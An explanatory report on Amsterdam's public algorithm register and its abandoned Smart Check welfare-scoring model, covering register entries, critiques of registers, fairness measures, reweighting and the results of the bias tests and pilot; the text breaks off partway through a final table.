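# Amsterdam's algorithm register and the Smart Check welfare experiment

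## What is Amsterdam's algorithm register, and what does it let the public see?

Amsterdam's algorithm register is a public website that describes the purpose, data and safeguards of the algorithms the city uses. The city opened the register in September 2020, together with Helsinki, and merged it into the Dutch government's national register on 1 January 2025. Between 2019 and 2023, Amsterdam also built and tested Smart Check, a model meant to identify welfare applications that needed closer review without treating any group unfairly, but abandoned it after a live trial. The register was supposed to let outsiders monitor such systems.

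An algorithm here means a set of instructions that a computer follows to turn data into a result. Some algorithms are rules that officials wrote, such as a test of whether an applicant's income is below a limit. Others come from machine learning, in which a program finds patterns linked to a known outcome in past cases and applies them to new ones. A risk-scoring model uses such patterns to estimate how likely it is that something is wrong with a case, such as a tax return or benefit claim, and officials then look at the highest scores first. A high score does not prove that anything is wrong, but it affects who gets investigated. If past investigations fell more heavily on some groups than on others, the model can reproduce that imbalance.

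In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax office relied partly on automated systems and wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021. The national data protection authority found the tax office's approach "unlawful, discriminatory and contrary to privacy legislation", according to Dutch News' *Government still using discriminatory algorithms to collect data* (2024). Rotterdam was also scoring people on welfare with its own machine-learning model, which it suspended in 2021.

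SyRI was a national system for detecting welfare fraud. *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021) reconstructs how it worked. Public bodies such as the tax authority, welfare agencies and municipalities agreed on risk indicators and gave their data to a foundation, the Information Bureau. The bureau replaced names with codes, combined the files and compared them with the indicators. It then restored the names in the suspicious cases and sent those cases to the social affairs ministry for a second look. One indicator the government gave as an example was a couple living together while registered at two addresses. The risk model, the algorithm that made the comparison and the ministry's own method all stayed secret, even from the judges in the SyRI case.

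In February 2020 a court in The Hague ruled that the SyRI legislation violated the right to privacy. The ruling applied only to SyRI. Legal experts took this to mean that councils could keep using algorithms if they did so openly and with restraint, Dutch News reported in *Amsterdam trials algorithm to track down illegal holiday lets* (2020). The holiday-let algorithm became one of the first entries in Amsterdam's register seven months later.

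### The launch

Amsterdam and Helsinki announced their registers on 28 September 2020, at a European summit on the future of the internet. *How Amsterdam helped shape Algorithm Register’s success* (2026), an article on the government news site Digital Government, dates Amsterdam's register to 2019, but reports from the launch confirm that the year was 2020. Saidot, a Finnish company that makes software for documenting AI systems, supplied the platform.

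Amsterdam's algorithm register had few entries at first. *Helsinki and Amsterdam launch AI registers to detail city systems* (Wray, 2020) described three Amsterdam systems: one that checks whether parking has been paid for, one that sorts residents' complaints about public space, and one that ranks reports of illegal holiday lets. Helsinki's entries were mostly chatbots. Amsterdam's register was a test version, and a city official told VentureBeat that it would grow to include all of the city's algorithms. By December it had four entries, according to *AI registers* (Nygren Modjeska, 2020).

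The plans for the register went further than what it contained. In a white paper, summarised on openresearch.amsterdam, the two cities proposed that governments everywhere document eight things about each system: its purpose and impact, who is accountable for it, its datasets, how it processes them, how it avoids discrimination, how humans oversee it, its risks and the measures against them, and how its results can be explained. The city also used a broad definition of an algorithm. According to *Transparency for smart cities*, it included any software that uses data analysis, statistics or self-learning to predict, decide or advise, so a fairly simple statistical tool would qualify.

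### One entry, field by field

The holiday-rental entry is a good example of what the public can see. It is now in the national Algorithm Register under the title *Enforcing illegal holiday rentals* and was last changed in September 2025.

Amsterdam residents may let their home to tourists for at most 30 nights a year, to no more than four people, and must notify the city. Neighbours and rental platforms report suspected violations. Enforcement staff cannot investigate every report at once, so the algorithm estimates how likely it is that the home at the reported address is illegally let, and staff start with the most likely cases. The algorithm runs only when a report comes in.

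The data field describes the model's inputs in detail. The model uses five years of earlier cases and two official registries. The population registry provides the occupants' names, dates of birth and death, and move-in and move-out dates. The buildings registry provides the type of dwelling, the floor area, the number of rooms and which floor the front door is on. The case files provide the date of the report, whether the person reporting was anonymous, what investigators found and how the case ended.

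The entry lists a random forest as the processing technique. This model averages the estimates of many decision trees, each of which reaches its estimate through a series of questions about the data in a case. Because nobody can follow hundreds of trees by eye, the city added a method called SHAP, which calculates how much each piece of data raised or lowered the score in each case. The employee sees this breakdown next to the score.

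The register entry describes human oversight in the most detail. The city says the algorithm has a substantial influence on the order in which staff handle reports, but it does not decide whether a rental is illegal. An inspector and an enforcement officer make that decision after desk research, a site visit and a discussion with colleagues. Staff attend a workshop on the risks of algorithms, and the city appointed someone to watch for staff trusting the scores too much.

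Protection against discrimination was one of the white paper's eight subjects, but the entry has no heading for it, and the fields for "considerations" and impact assessments are empty. The entry shows that the model uses dates of birth, but not whether anyone checked if scores differed between age groups or neighbourhoods. The passage on performance explains in general terms how the city kept the model from fitting old cases too closely. It does not state how often high-scoring cases turned out to be illegal lets, which is probably what an outsider would most like to know.

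The entry gives a general email address for contact, whereas VentureBeat described entries that named the person responsible when the register launched. It lists the system as "out of use" without giving a reason, and gives the begin date as July 2022, although the system was already in the register in 2020.

The Algorithm Register's parking entry, *Tax enforcement*, is fuller and more recent, last changed in July 2026. It describes how camera cars patrol more than 190,000 parking spaces, read number plates and check them against a national database of parking rights. If a car has no valid right to park, a human inspector checks the photographs for signs that it was loading or stopped at a traffic light before the city issues a fine. The entry also explains how long the city keeps the data and how to object within six weeks. It rates the system as low risk and lists misread number plates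 as the main danger.

IamExpat's *Scan cars issue around 500.000 incorrect parking fines* reports other dangers that the data protection authority sees in scan cars across the Netherlands. The algorithms cannot tell a parked car from one that has stopped to unload, and drivers with a disability permit get fines when the permit is not linked to their plate. The figure of 500,000 is national, and Amsterdam's share of it could be small. The city writes the register's entries itself, so they contain the risks it has thought of. Someone who read only the register would not learn of the permit error, which has nothing to do with misreading a plate.

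### The city's other tools

The register describes algorithms, but Amsterdam decides whether to use them through other procedures. In 2020 it adopted a governance framework with checks for privacy, bias and legality, which departments are to apply before they use an algorithm. A set of quality criteria covers the requirements step by step. One official told Digital Government that the first step is to ask whether the city should want the algorithm at all. Project teams use an ethical information sheet (*ethische bijsluiter*, named after the leaflet in a box of medicine) to discuss the value and drawbacks of what they are building.

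Amsterdam's standard contract terms require companies that sell it algorithms to provide enough information for the city to explain the systems and have them audited. The Fairness Handbook, a 2022 guide for people who build models, covers how to measure whether a model treats groups differently and how to correct it if it does.

It is hard to tell from outside how thoroughly departments use all this, but the register gives some indication. In April 2026 Amsterdam's page in the national register, the Algorithm Register's *Municipality of Amsterdam*, held 61 entries, and in 33 of them the field for impact assessments was empty. Many of those 33 concern harmless things like groundwater models, but 11 were among the 32 entries that the city itself classed as "impactful". One of these 11 was a face-comparison tool, in use, for catching look-alike fraud when people register with the city. Only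 three of the 61 entries listed the Dutch human rights assessment for algorithms. Someone may have done an assessment even where the field is empty, but the public cannot find out from the register.

### Is the register worth having?

The argument about this began within weeks of the launch, when the philosopher Luciano Floridi, then at Oxford, welcomed both registers in *Artificial Intelligence as a Public Service*. He liked that they presented AI as ordinary municipal technology, used for things like parking and potholes, and that other cities could copy them and learn from one another's mistakes. But he wrote that openness alone might not create trust, and that residents' feedback should have "real teeth" and come early enough to shape a system. He still thought the registers would do good even if nobody read them: "It does not matter whether anyone actually will check the registers."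 In his view, the possibility that someone might look would be enough to improve officials' behaviour.

Corinne Cath and Fieke Jansen, two researchers who had done fieldwork on Dutch digital government, thought this far too generous. Cath and Jansen (2021), in *Dutch Comfort*, pointed out that Amsterdam's register held three entries, all for fairly uncontentious uses. Registration was voluntary. Welfare and law enforcement, where algorithms had done the most harm, were missing. So was anything that the police or private companies ran in the city's streets, including police trials of facial recognition. And during 2021 two entries disappeared from the register's front page without explanation. One was a system that recognised people's gait to monitor distancing during the pandemic. (Its page was still online for anyone who knew where to look.)

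Their deeper objection was that a register lists a system only after it exists, and so skips the question of whether the city should have built it. They called the result "ethics theater", by analogy with airport security measures that make people feel safe without making them much safer. They replied to Floridi's point about watching that people, themselves included, had been watching for years, and that this had often not been enough to hold anyone to account.

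Some of this criticism is now out of date, though the objection about timing is less so. Cath and Jansen doubted that the city would ever register its most sensitive systems. By April 2026 the register included a form that can automatically award a benefit to self-employed people, a system that deducts other income from welfare payments, and Smart Check, listed as out of use.

Esther Nieuwenhuizen, a researcher at Utrecht University, interviewed 27 people in the Netherlands and analysed 33 policy documents for *Algorithm Registers* (2025). Some of the interviewees worked for public bodies that publish registers. The others came from oversight authorities and watchdog groups, the registers' most likely serious readers. An interim presentation, *AI Registers for Public Organizations* (Nieuwenhuizen and van Vliet, 2023), reports that the first 20 interviews were with six managers, seven people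 from oversight authorities and seven from watchdogs.

She found that public bodies do disclose information selectively, and that the watchdogs and authorities did not find the result useful. *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* (Peljto, Heilmann and Cerrato, 2026), a review of the field, cites her findings that more than half of Dutch municipalities had registered nothing and that only 5% of entries included a fundamental rights assessment. This is close to Cath and Jansen's account, but she also found what she calls a disciplining effect. To fill in an entry, civil servants have to ask what a system's legal basis is, what could go wrong and whether they can justify using it, and some of them would not otherwise have asked. She concludes that registers are at present "a meaningful box-ticking exercise" for organisations but not a meaningful tool for transparency.

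This partly supports Floridi's argument, since officials do seem to behave differently when they have to publish. The effect is modest, though, and she describes it as a potential one. Her interviews also leave out ordinary residents, so they don't show what a register does for someone who has just received a letter from the welfare office. She considers professional intermediaries a better audience anyway, because they have the skill to use the information. At least one such group, the digital rights organisation Bits of Freedom, does use it. Its report *Naleving van de AVG omtrent algoritmen bij de tien grootste gemeenten* (Bagchi, 2025) drew on the national register to examine how ten cities, including Amsterdam, comply with privacy law.

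A smaller study shows where such readers get stuck. Researchers at TU Delft presented the plan for it in *The map is not the territory*, at a 2025 workshop of CHI, the main conference on human-computer interaction. De Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026) report the finished study in *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*. They used one entry from another Dutch city's register, on a tool called Avola, which advises caseworkers on whether a welfare applicant qualifies. Avola applies encoded welfare rules and does not learn from data. Eight people took part: four municipal employees, two people from a municipal ombudsman's office and two from civil society organisations. In the main exercise, six of them marked what was missing or unclear on a large printed map of the system, based mostly on the register entry.

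The entry stressed that a caseworker always has the last word, but the researchers found no description of the conditions under which caseworkers decide, such as how much time they have or how easily they can depart from the tool's advice. The entry mentioned a complaints procedure but didn't make clear what happens to a complaint. For the privacy and human rights assessments, it recorded only "Yes". The city let the researchers read the human rights assessment, which included a question about how the city measured errors. The answer was that errors happen but are too marginal to quantify. One of the ombudsman's staff said that the register gave "the illusion of explanatory power".

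A study of eight people and one entry, in a city other than Amsterdam, is a thin basis for general conclusions. But the gap is the same as in Amsterdam's holiday-rental entry, which explains in detail how the system is meant to work but gives no figure for how often it goes wrong.

### From city register to national register

The national register opened in December 2022. Amsterdam, which had advised on it, merged its own register into it two years later to save on running costs. Digital Government reports that more than 500 public bodies had published over 1,300 algorithms by April 2026. *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (Das and Guha, 2026) found 1,507 records that summer. The interior ministry wants 1,600 by the end of the year and has asked the government's audit service to check how consistently organisations fill in their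 entries.

Das and Guha compared 17 registers and inventories from around the world, and the Dutch national register does fairly well. It is one of only two with a field for risks and one of two with a field for the legal basis, but it has no field for appeals or outside evaluation. They also compared it with Public Sector Tech Watch, a European catalogue that lists 168 Dutch uses of AI, and could match only nine of these to a record in the register. Differences in naming and in what each source counts as one system may explain part of that, but the register's 1,507 records clearly don't cover every system in use.

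The format also doesn't require entries to be complete. Peljto and colleagues describe even the most developed register standards, including the Dutch one, as voluntary, and Amsterdam's entries do have blank fields.

The EU's AI Act imposes a narrower legal duty. Public authorities will have to register their use of high-risk AI systems, including those for deciding who is eligible for public benefits, in a new European database. Entries on law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control go into a section that the public cannot see. When adopted in 2024, the Act set August 2026 as the start date for the high-risk rules. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest.

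The Act also covers only what it defines as AI. The Commission's guidance excludes linear and logistic regression, two standard statistical methods, and Peljto and colleagues note a concern that simple rule-based scoring could also fall outside the definition. Amsterdam's 2020 definition was broad enough to include both. A plain formula that sorts welfare claims could therefore belong in the voluntary Dutch register but be absent from the mandatory European one.

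## How did Smart Check score applicants, and what did the city mean by "fair"?

Smart Check was meant to improve how Amsterdam decided which welfare applications needed a closer look.

### The route of an application

When a resident applies for welfare, an employee of the city's income support department reads the form and supporting documents. Many applications are clear from these alone. If the papers are incomplete or something looks suspicious, the employee can pass the application to the enforcement department. Staff there have wider powers, which include requesting bank records, summoning the applicant to city hall and in some cases visiting the home unannounced, according to *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (Pulitzer Center, 2025), an article by MIT Technology Review, the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw.

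An investigation may delay payments, and it can end in a rejection, a lower benefit or just a request to correct the paperwork. Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to the city and former fraud investigator, gave the reporters figures showing that more than half of investigations of applications find no wrongdoing.

The city's earlier methods were cruder. Until 2007 its policy was to visit every applicant at home. It also used a "Fraud Scorecard", since discontinued, that counted education, neighbourhood, parenthood and gender as risk factors.

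Smart Check changed the first step. *Researchworthiness* (a machine translation of the Dutch for "investigation-worthiness"), its entry in the national Algorithm Register, describes the new process. The model labelled every application as investigation-worthy or not. If it flagged an application, an enforcement employee checked whether the label was justified and could send the application back for normal handling. Otherwise, a second enforcement employee investigated and wrote an opinion, and someone in income support made the final decision. Unflagged applications stayed with income support, where an employee could still refer them to enforcement.

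The city stresses in the entry that the algorithm "only advises", which is accurate for the decision on the benefit, since a person always made it. But Pulitzer Center reports that the city intended the model eventually to replace the caseworker who makes the first selection, which would have made that selection automatic. The enforcement employee checking a flag would also have known that it came from the model. The city planned training and work instructions to stop staff from trusting the flag too much.

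### The aims

The city wanted to investigate fewer applicants, reject a higher share of those it investigated, avoid bias against vulnerable groups and outperform its caseworkers. Lighthouse found these aims in internal documents that the city released to it, and describes them in *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the methodology behind the 2025 article. One document projected that the model would keep up to 125 Amsterdammers out of debt collection and save €2.4 million a year. Catching an error at the application stage prevents debt because people who receive welfare they are not entitled to may have to pay it back.

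Any office can cut the number of investigations by being less suspicious. To prevent more debts as well, the model had to be better than the caseworkers at identifying applications with something wrong.

### From application to score

The city chose a type of model called an explainable boosting machine. Nori, Jenkins and colleagues (2019), in *InterpretML*, published the first implementation, at Microsoft. For a model with 15 features, as Smart Check had, the basic formula is:

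g(E[y]) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f₁₅(x₁₅)

Here y is 1 if an application is investigation-worthy and 0 if not, so E[y] is the estimated probability that an application is investigation-worthy. Each x is one fact about the applicant, and each f is a curve or table, learned from past cases, that turns that fact into a positive or negative number. The model adds these numbers to a fixed starting value, β₀. The link function g connects the total to a probability, and for yes/no outcomes it is normally the logarithm of the odds. Smart Check flagged applications with a score above 0.56, which corresponds to a total above about 0.24 on the log-odds scale.

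In an example with invented numbers, the starting value is −0.2. An applicant's earlier benefits add 0.4, their assets subtract 0.1, the number of addresses on file adds 0.2, and the other twelve features cancel out. The total is 0.3, which converts to a score of 0.57, and the application is flagged. Without the 0.2 from the addresses, the score would be 0.52 and the application would not be flagged.

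Training adjusts the curves one feature at a time, making a very small correction to each and cycling through all the features many times. This keeps the order of the features from mattering and spreads the effect of overlapping features across their curves. The method can also add terms for pairs of features, f(xᵢ, xⱼ), when a combination has an effect that the separate curves miss.

The random forest that Amsterdam used for holiday rentals needed a separate method to explain its scores. An explainable boosting machine doesn't, because the breakdown that explains a score is also how the score is calculated. It seems to lose little accuracy as a result. Nori and colleagues compared it with four other methods on five standard datasets, and it came first or joint first on four of the five.

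The features included whether someone had applied for or received benefits before, their total assets and the number of addresses they had on file. The register entry also mentions income and housing situation. The city left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postcodes because they can reveal ethnicity indirectly.

Withholding demographic characteristics from the model did not guarantee equal treatment. The City of Amsterdam's *Fairness Handbook* (2022) gives the example of a British school whose admissions model hardly ever selects foreign applicants. Deleting nationality from the data changes nothing, because postcode carries much the same information. Smart Check's designers knew that its features might also stand in for demographic groups. To find out, the city had to compare results group by group, which required the characteristics it had withheld from the model.

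### Learning from past investigations

The training data came from about 3,400 earlier investigations of welfare recipients by city employees. The employees' conclusions were the labels that the model learned to predict. The city admitted that the labelling was open to subjective interpretation.

Sennay Ghebreab, director of the University of Amsterdam's Civic AI Lab, whom the city consulted, pointed out that labels like these can pass on any bias the caseworkers had. Staff at the Dutch national student finance agency, for example, picked students with a non-European migration background for home visits six times as often as those of Dutch or European origin when they chose by hand, according to Weerts (2026) in *Algoritmes en Discriminatie*, a report for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights. Labels can mislead even when caseworkers label cases honestly. If people make more mistakes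 on a form because Dutch is not their first language, a loose definition of fraud will count against them.

The training cases also differed from ordinary applications. More than half had the label investigation-worthy, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in the normal process. A model trained on such a mixture will give ordinary applicants scores that are too high. Suppose that half the training cases but only 7% of new applications were investigation-worthy, and that the two sets were otherwise alike. A score of 0.56 would then correspond to a real probability of about 9%. (This is the author's calculation, and the true share of investigation-worthy applications is unknown, since caseworkers do not flag every one.)

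### Four outcomes and four measures

A yes/no prediction has four possible outcomes. A true positive (TP) is an application that the model flags and that warrants investigation. A false positive (FP) is one that it flags wrongly. A true negative (TN) is an application in good order that it does not flag, and a false negative (FN) is one that it should have flagged but did not.

Lighthouse published percentages for the first version of Smart Check, comparing applicants with and without Dutch nationality. Converted into people, they give the following.

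| Per 1,000 applicants | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Rightly flagged (TP) | 209 | 354 |
| Wrongly flagged (FP) | 137 | 177 |
| Rightly left alone (TN) | 393 | 226 |
| Missed (FN) | 261 | 243 |

Several tests of fairness use these counts. Each requires one number to be the same for both groups.

| Measure | Formula | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | (TP + FP) / everyone | 34.58% | 53.04% |
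| False discovery rate | FP / (TP + FP) | 39.60% | 33.33% |
| False positive share | FP / everyone | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| False positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | 25.86% | 43.88% |

Statistical parity requires the same share of each group to be flagged, regardless of whether the flags are right. The false discovery rate is the proportion of flagged people who should not have been flagged. The false positive share is the proportion of all people in a group who are wrongly flagged. The false positive rate is the proportion of people with applications in order who are wrongly flagged.

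All rows of the table describe the same model. It treated non-Dutch applicants worse by three of these measures, but it treated Dutch applicants worse by the false discovery rate, because a flag on a Dutch applicant was more often a mistake.

The figures need some caution. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so the reporters wrote tests, city staff ran them on the real data and the reporters received only totals, as Lighthouse explains in *The Limits of Ethical AI*. When the city repeated parts of the analysis, it could not fully reproduce its own results. Lighthouse obtained totals for three datasets (the training and test data, the pre-pilot and the pilot) but does not specify which of them these percentages describe. The pre-pilot seems the most likely source, because non-Dutch applicants were 1.29 times as likely to be wrongly flagged, which fits the 30% gap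 Lighthouse reports for it. However, about half the people in the table were investigation-worthy, which looks more like the training data.

### Why the city chose false positive share

Amsterdam decided that the false positive share should be equal across groups. An investigation without good cause harms the person investigated, and the city wanted to spread that burden evenly. It rejected the false discovery rate, arguing that this metric measures how efficiently the model predicts and does not capture the overall effect on vulnerable groups.

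The *Fairness Handbook* also leads to the false positive share. One of the questions in its decision tree, which comes from the University of Chicago, is whether an intervention helps people or punishes them. For punitive interventions, the tree offers three measures, one of which, "group-size adjusted false positives", has the same formula as the false positive share. The City of Amsterdam also notes a practical advantage. Calculating the measure requires only the number of wrong flags and the size of the group, so it can be used even when nobody knows how many of the unflagged applications were in order.

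That is an advantage in welfare checks, where the city normally learns the truth only about people it investigates. Weerts writes that a reliable false positive rate cannot be calculated from such data without further assumptions. She also warns organisations not to rely on the decision tree, and says they should be able to justify why a measure suits their particular algorithm.

The city's measure suits its stated purpose less well than it first appears to. Only people whose applications are in order can suffer a needless investigation, but the false positive share divides by everyone. The two measures are related as follows:

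false positive share = false positive rate × (1 − base rate)

Lighthouse's percentages imply that about 47% of Dutch applicants and 60% of non-Dutch applicants had applications that were not in order. (These base rates and the results derived from them are the author's calculations.) Suppose the city had reduced the share of non-Dutch applicants wrongly flagged to the Dutch level of 13.7%. Each group would then have 137 wrong flags per 1,000 applicants. But the non-Dutch flags would come from about 403 people whose applications were in order, compared with 530 in the Dutch group. Among these people, a non-Dutch applicant would have a 34% chance of being flagged and a Dutch applicant 26%. The model would have passed the city's test while still being about a third more likely to wrongly flag a non-Dutch applicant whose application was in order than a Dutch one.

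This matters less when fewer applications merit investigation. If the base rates were 5% and 10%, nearly all applications in both groups would be in order, and equal shares would leave the two false positive rates within about 6% of each other. The base rates among ordinary applicants are probably closer to these, so the choice of measure could have distorted the city's tests more than it would have distorted daily use.

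All four measures share a further problem, because the base rates come from the judgments of city staff. If staff were too ready to label non-Dutch applications investigation-worthy, their true base rate is below 60%, and some of the 354 "rightly flagged" people were wrongly flagged. An early question in the handbook's decision tree is whether the labels can be trusted. The tree leads users who answer no to counterfactual fairness instead of error measures, which means checking whether the prediction would change if the same person had belonged to another group. The city had reason to consider that branch, given what it admitted about its labels. In practice, few would have taken it. Weerts interviewed 14 data professionals in and around the Dutch public sector and found that they hardly use such methods, which are complicated and depend on assumptions about cause and effect.

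### Why the measures conflict

Two proofs show that a model usually cannot be fair by every measure. Both grew out of an argument over COMPAS, an American tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica had found that COMPAS wrongly marked black defendants as high-risk far more often than white defendants. The company behind it replied that a high-risk label was equally reliable for both groups.

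Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that both findings could be true, and that one led to the other. Her equation, rewritten with the false discovery rate, is:

FPR = p / (1 − p) × FDR / (1 − FDR) × (1 − FNR)

FPR is the false positive rate, p is the base rate, FDR is the false discovery rate, and FNR is the false negative rate, the proportion of people with the property in question whom the tool misses. If two groups have the same FDR and FNR but different base rates, their FPRs must differ unless the tool makes no false positives. In the COMPAS data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended.

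Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for scores with no cut-off applied. Their first condition is that a given score should correspond to the same probability of having the predicted property in each group. The second is that people who have the property should get the same average score in each group, and the third is that people who don't have it should too. All three can hold together only if prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal. Even coming close to meeting all three requires coming close to one of those two cases. The theorem applies to any way of assigning scores, including human judgment.

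For Smart Check, the formula linking the false positive share to the false positive rate is enough to show the conflict. If base rates differ between groups and the model wrongly flags anyone, those two measures cannot both be equal across groups, so the four measures in the table cannot all be equal either.

The theorems rule out full equality on every measure but allow improvement on several at once. Lighthouse Reports overstates them when it writes that reducing bias by one definition "will always result in increased bias according to another definition", which the methodology presents as mathematically guaranteed. The share flagged, the false discovery rate and the false positive share can even all be equal across groups, since the first multiplied by the second gives the third. A perfect model would have flagged 47% of Dutch applicants and 60% of the others, a smaller gap than the real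 model's, and would have had no gap on the other three measures. More accurate prediction can therefore narrow every gap in the table.

The warning applies better when a city can adjust a model but cannot make it more accurate. For example, raising the threshold for non-Dutch applicants would have brought their false positive rate closer to that of Dutch applicants. But it would probably also have lowered their false discovery rate, which was already below the Dutch rate, and so widened that gap.

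## What did the bias tests and the live pilot find?

Amsterdam tested Smart Check on past applications and then on new ones, and the two tests found bias against opposite groups.

### Where the figures come from

The figures come from the city's own tests and from the audit that Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and Trouw published in June 2025. The audit began with a public records request in January 2023. Amsterdam complied at once, which surprised Lighthouse Reports because it had fought for more than a year to get similar material in other investigations.

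City staff ran the reporters' tests over eight months and returned counts of the model's right and wrong predictions before and after the city corrected it for bias. The counts covered gender, Dutch citizenship, Western citizenship, full-time and part-time parenthood, and whether someone was under 30, 40 or 50.

Under this arrangement, the city could have supplied false totals. The reporters saw no sign that it did, and the totals largely agree with the city's internal reports. The reporters worried more that the city failed to recreate the original split between training and test cases. The city's new figures for the corrected model also differed from those in its earlier bias report by more than rounding could explain, though Lighthouse considers the results substantively the same. Large gaps between groups are therefore more reliable than small ones.

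### The first model and the caseworkers

For the pre-pilot, the city's analytics team ran the first version of the model in May 2022 on applications from 26 April 2021 to 28 March 2022. Experts then re-investigated the applications the model had flagged, with no consequences for the applicants.

The city compared groups by false positive share, its chosen measure of fairness. Non-Dutch applicants were about 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch ones, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as people with a Western one. The model was 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women, according to the Pulitzer Center.

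The city ran the same kind of test on its caseworkers, which organisations rarely do before they introduce an algorithm. The caseworkers showed the opposite bias and were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. Lighthouse still found the model worse overall because it was more biased against vulnerable groups than the caseworkers were.

The model was trained on the work of city staff, yet its bias ran opposite to theirs. One possible reason is that it learned from the outcomes of investigations, not from who was selected for them. If caseworkers referred non-Dutch applicants for investigation only when they were fairly sure something was wrong, but referred Dutch applicants more readily, more of the Dutch investigations would find nothing. A model trained on those results would rate non-Dutch applications as riskier, even if both groups made mistakes equally often. This is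 a conjecture, but Weerts warns of this kind of distortion when a dataset comes from past selection rather than a random sample.

### How reweighting works

The city tried to correct the nationality bias but not the others. It used reweighting, which changes how much each past case counts during training.

The standard formula takes the number of cases a group would have if nationality and label were unrelated, and divides it by the number it actually has. In an invented set of 1,000 training cases, 600 are Western and 400 are non-Western. Overall, 60% are investigation-worthy, including 50% of the Western cases and 75% of the non-Western cases.

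| Nationality and label | Actual cases | Cases if unrelated | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western, investigation-worthy | 300 | 360 | 1.2 |
| Western, in order | 300 | 240 | 0.8 |
| Non-Western, investigation-worthy | 300 | 240 | 0.8 |
| Non-Western, in order | 100 | 160 | 1.6 |

The first row's 360, for example, is 60% of the 600 Western cases, and 360 divided by 300 gives a weight of 1.2. With all four weights applied, 60% of each group is investigation-worthy. During training, a mistake about a non-Western applicant whose papers were in order now counts twice as much as the same mistake about a Western one. If having several addresses on file had raised the score mainly because it was common among non-Western applicants, it would now raise the score less. Nationality is used only to set the weights and is not an input to the model.

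Lighthouse gives the directions of the city's four weights, which match those in the example, but not their sizes or the formula behind them. The standard formula produces these directions whenever non-Western cases are labelled investigation-worthy more often, but other formulas could too, so it is uncertain which one the city used.

The standard formula also doesn't target the fairness measure the city had chosen. It removes the link between nationality and the label in the training data, which should make the model flag more similar shares of each group. Only later testing can show whether the false positive shares also become equal.

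Western and non-Western applicants ended up with almost the same false positive share, as did Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. The Pulitzer Center reports that internal tests also showed the model to be 20% more accurate than caseworkers at identifying applications that deserved a closer look, but it doesn't say how the city measured accuracy. The model now looked both fairer and better than the city's existing process.

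The bias against men remained, and the gap in the false discovery rate between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants widened substantially. Flags on Dutch applicants had already been wrong more often than flags on non-Dutch applicants, and the new weights made the model more likely to flag people like them.

Full-time parents had been more likely than others to be wrongly flagged, and reweighting made this worse. The city did not notice, because its bias analysis did not include whether applicants had children.

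### Overlapping groups and the law

Hans de Zwart, a former director of the digital rights organisation Bits of Freedom, had been advising the city informally on its AI systems for nearly two years when he saw the plan for Smart Check in February 2023. He wrote to officials that reweighting might reduce bias against people with a migration background overall but still leave the model unfair to women in that group. Even if the city fixed that, he wrote, the model might still be unfair to those women in certain postcodes, and such biases would be hard to detect.

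An invented example shows how this can happen. Four groups have 100 people each, and the model wrongly flags 20 Western men, 10 Western women, 10 non-Western men and 20 non-Western women. A test by gender finds 30 wrongly flagged men and 30 wrongly flagged women. A test by nationality finds 30 Western and 30 non-Western people. The model passes both tests, but it is twice as likely to wrongly flag a non-Western woman as a Western woman.

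The counts the city gave the reporters cover one characteristic at a time, so they can't show whether Smart Check had this problem. Testing every combination wouldn't fully solve this, because the groups soon become too small to measure.

Weerts concludes that adjusting a model until it meets a numerical target does not effectively prevent discrimination unless someone first finds out what caused the gap, and that it can do harm. Her report for the human rights institute examines the family of methods that includes reweighting, but does not assess Smart Check.

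A gap in error rates can have several causes. The model may be less accurate for one group, in which case better data would help. The labels may be biased, or they may be correct and reflect a real inequality, for example if one group has more trouble with a complicated form. A correction based only on the size of the gap doesn't distinguish between these causes. If the labels are biased, nobody can tell from the data which people were labelled wrongly, so equalising the totals may help the wrong individuals. A gap can also close because the better-treated group is now treated worse. She told Cursor, Eindhoven University of Technology's news site, in *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination* that there are "a billion ways" to meet a target such as selecting equal numbers of men and women.

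The cause also matters legally. Dutch law generally forbids treating people differently because of a protected characteristic such as ethnicity or sex. One exception is positive action, which favours women or ethnic and cultural minorities to reduce an actual disadvantage and must be proportionate. According to Weerts, better data and more accurate prediction clearly serve to prevent discrimination. Steering a model to offset existing social inequality is harder to classify, because it may amount to positive action. Whether Amsterdam's weights count as preventing discrimination or as positive action would therefore depend on why the first model wrongly flagged so many non-Western applicants, which the published accounts do not establish.

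None of the 14 data professionals she interviewed reported using these correction methods, and several were reluctant to. They preferred to look for the cause of a gap and address it, so Amsterdam's approach was unusual.

### The pilot

In the pilot the model scored nearly 1,600 new applications, and this time a flag could lead to a real investigation.

Sources differ on when the pilot ran. Pulitzer Center says officials set the start for March 2023. The Algorithm Register entry gives April to July, but it describes the pilot as still to be evaluated and separately lists September as the end date. Lighthouse, which wrote afterwards and had the pilot data, gives June to August. The first two sources most likely give planned dates that were later pushed back.

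A more important disagreement is whether caseworkers and the model judged the same applications. The article that Pulitzer Center published says a human would review each application at the same time as the model. Lighthouse's methodology says the model fully replaced the caseworker process, so the city could no longer compare the two. The procedure in the register entry supports the methodology, since the model selects applications first and an enforcement employee then checks the ones it flags. That employee may be the human reviewer the article describes.

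If so, the pilot had no control group, and any claim that the model did better or worse than caseworkers is based on a comparison with their earlier record on different applicants.

By that comparison the pilot failed. It led to more investigations instead of fewer, and the likelihood of finding an application worth investigating barely changed. The bias also returned, mostly against the opposite groups, as this table shows.

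| Who was more likely to be wrongly flagged? | By nationality | By gender |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
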